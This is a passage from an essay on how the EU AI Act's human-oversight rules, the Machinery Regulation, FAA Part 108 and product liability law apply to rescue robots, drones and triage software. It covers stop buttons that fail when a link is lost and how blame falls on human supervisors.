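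### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act (2024/1689) goes beyond movement and covers what the software concludes. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, whose developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
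- remain aware that people tend to rely on automated output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The organisation that uses the system also has duties. Under Article 26, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

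The second item on the list is unusual for a law because it requires protection against a mental habit, over-reliance, and it is also the hardest to check. Most of the DroneResponse experts accepted a drone's mistaken sighting of a person, and an on-screen warning about over-reliance might not have changed that. A test with planted errors would be better evidence of compliance than a warning.

Emergency triage software is the clearest example of a rescue technology that the Act treats as high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software like RoboScout's appears to be covered. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. A program that only marked people's positions on a map might qualify, but one that assigns triage categories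 probably would not, because the categories change whom a medic treats first.

Under the DARPA contest rules, no team member could correct a category. Article 14 doesn't require a paramedic at the base station, and a developer could argue that the medic overrides the software whenever she treats someone with a yellow pin before someone with a red one. This argument works for a wrong pin but is weak when a casualty has no pin, because the medic then has no output to disregard.

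The robots themselves are harder to classify. In the text adopted in 2024, an AI system in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an independent assessment before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment only for a short list of products, including safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A simple laser sensor that stops the robot in front of a wall wouldn't qualify. A neural network that recognises cracked slabs might, but it is unclear whether a network still counts as self-evolving if its developers trained it once and then froze it.

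| System | Machinery Regulation | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot for a fire brigade | Applies | Only if AI performs a safety function that needs independent assessment |
| Search drone | Excluded, as air transport | No direct duty for the aircraft's safety systems, which come under aviation law |
| Evacuation robot built for an army | Excluded | Excluded if its use is exclusively military |
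| Robot built for a reactor | Excluded if meeting the ordinary rules could undermine nuclear safety | Probably doesn't apply if the machinery rules don't |
| Software that sorts casualties | Applies only if it is a safety component of a machine | Applies, unless an exemption does |

The exclusions cover several robots that people have used in emergencies. The Ukrainian evacuation robots are military and also outside the EU, and Quince might have fallen under the nuclear exclusion after its conversion. The AI Act still applies to a robot that both an army and a civilian fire service use, because it exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially built for the police, but the AI Act has no matching exemption.

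In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July and gives new dates for the high-risk duties. For listed uses such as triage, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, a European rescue service can buy triage software that nobody has designed to Article 14. (The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus also dealt with the overlap between the AI Act and product laws, so a robot manufacturer would need to check the amended text before relying on the link between the Act and machinery.)

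### A working button and a dead link

Suppose a search robot has gone behind two concrete walls and hasn't received a signal for four minutes. When its supervisor presses the stop button, a light on her console confirms that the command has gone out, but the robot keeps crawling because the command doesn't reach it.

The proposed Part 108 wouldn't cover this robot, but it would apply to a drone in the same position. The proposal makes flight safety depend mainly on the aircraft's own automation, which must keep it stable and clear of other traffic even in abnormal conditions. Losing the coordinator matters less if the drone doesn't depend on her to avoid a crash. But the drone could meet these requirements and still be searching the wrong valley, and she couldn't redirect it.

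On a strict reading, the Machinery Regulation requires the opposite. An autonomous machine must not be able to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. A robot that can neither send information nor receive orders arguably has no active supervisory function, so it should stop. Stopping whenever contact was lost would have ended much of the exploration in the Subterranean Challenge.

A manufacturer could avoid that result in two ways, because the Regulation requires the function only "where relevant" and its definition of supervision includes discontinuous supervision. The manufacturer could argue that a robot which reports every ten minutes is under discontinuous supervision between reports. This seems reasonable for a mine or field cleared of people. It is less convincing in a building where survivors may be under the floor, since the supervisor can't see the area or stop the robot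 when it reaches them. Regulators will have to decide how long a gap between reports can last before supervision has ended.

The Regulation is plainer about remotely driven robots, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Stopping suits most machines but can be dangerous with a patient aboard. The general requirements for emergency stops are more flexible. They call for stopping a dangerous process without creating additional risks, and they allow protective movements where necessary. A civilian evacuation robot that needs to keep driving would fit that reasoning better than the rule on lost signals.

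Article 14 seems to fail the supervisor in a different way. It requires a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use, and it mentions a stop button. A manufacturer could satisfy this wording by pointing to the button on the console only if oversight is judged by the equipment provided rather than by its effect. If it is judged by its effect, a button whose command never reaches the robot is one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warn about. A robot that halts itself in a safe place when contact breaks might satisfy the article's phrase "similar procedure", but then the manufacturer decided in advance to interrupt the mission and the supervisor has done nothing.

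The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow either interpretation. The better one here is that a planned loss of contact is part of the system's normal use. The manufacturer would then have to show what the robot does while out of contact, how the supervisor can set limits beforehand, and how she learns that the link is gone. The priorities that CSIRO's supervisor set in advance influenced an unreachable robot more than a stop button could have.

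The last of those requirements would cost little to meet. The console could show "stop sent" and "stop received" as separate messages, with the second appearing only when the robot acknowledged the command. If the stop failed, the supervisor would know and could send a second robot or warn the people inside.

### Who takes the blame

If the robot behind the walls brings debris down on a survivor, investigators will soon want to talk to its supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger to people in the supervisor's position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the system's reputation, even when the operator had little control over what the system did.

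One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room showed that the command to close the valve had been sent, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them. The robot supervisor's console has the same fault if its light shows only that the stop command was sent.

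A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 supports the argument but also shows its limits. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. They also found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers who become complacent when automation works well. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

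She had a working brake pedal and should have been watching the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. A robot supervisor whose link is dead has a much stronger defence. Under the conditions described earlier for a meaningful override, the supervisor lacks causal power, and paying closer attention wouldn't provide it. The supervisor could still be at fault for something done earlier, such as sending the robot in without setting a fallback.

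The usual reply to Elish is that the law can hold organisations and manufacturers responsible instead. In the passage that DroneXL quotes, the FAA proposes that Part 108 move certain responsibilities "from individuals to organizations". In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

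That presumption could matter a great deal in rescue work. If someone trapped under a slab dies during a rescue, the manufacturer will argue that he would have died anyway, because he was already in danger before the robot arrived. Without access to the robot's data, his family would have little chance of showing otherwise.

The reply has weaknesses, though. Part 108 makes the company responsible, but it also makes the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority" on safe operation. The FAA's fact sheet on the proposal lists the names of the staff assigned to each flight among the records operators must keep. These records are useful to investigators, but they also make it easy to blame those staff first. Public rescue services often have some legal immunity from damages claims, so it may be harder to hold a fire department liable than a delivery company.

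Liability rules also can't protect a supervisor from blame. An insurer can pay the family while the supervisor loses her job, and Elish's argument is largely about what happens to the supervisor. In the Arizona case, Uber settled with the victim's relatives within weeks, but the driver was still prosecuted. A supervisor needs protection from employers and prosecutors who confuse being in charge on paper with being able to act.

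It is also not always clear who counts as the manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties. A fire brigade that reprograms its robot to keep driving when the link breaks could take on those duties if the change creates a new hazard and calls for new protective measures. That would give brigades a legal reason not to correct a bad factory setting.

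Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, held workshops with rescue workers to find out which of the workers' values robots might bring into conflict. *Ethical Concerns in Rescue Robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) reviews the literature and identifies seven themes, including responsibility and false or excessive expectations of what robots can do.

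The two themes are connected. A commander who thinks the stop button always works will approve a riskier search and be more inclined to blame the supervisor when it goes wrong. Fear of blame can also change how the supervisor uses the robot. Because stopping the robot looks cautious in a report, she may do it whenever she is unsure, even when somebody is waiting for the robot. Neither study measured whether supervisors do this, and the workshops can't show how common it is. But the incentive is clear, and a rescue service could reduce it by reviewing unnecessary stops as carefully as accidents.

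To judge a supervisor fairly, investigators need records of what she was able to do as well as what she did. Part 108 would require operators to report any loss of control, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the Machinery Regulation requires some safety software to keep data on its decisions for a year. For the supervisor whose link failed, the most useful log entry would be the time of the last command the robot acknowledged. If the robot reached the slab three minutes later, investigators could look instead at the people who chose what it does when it loses contact.
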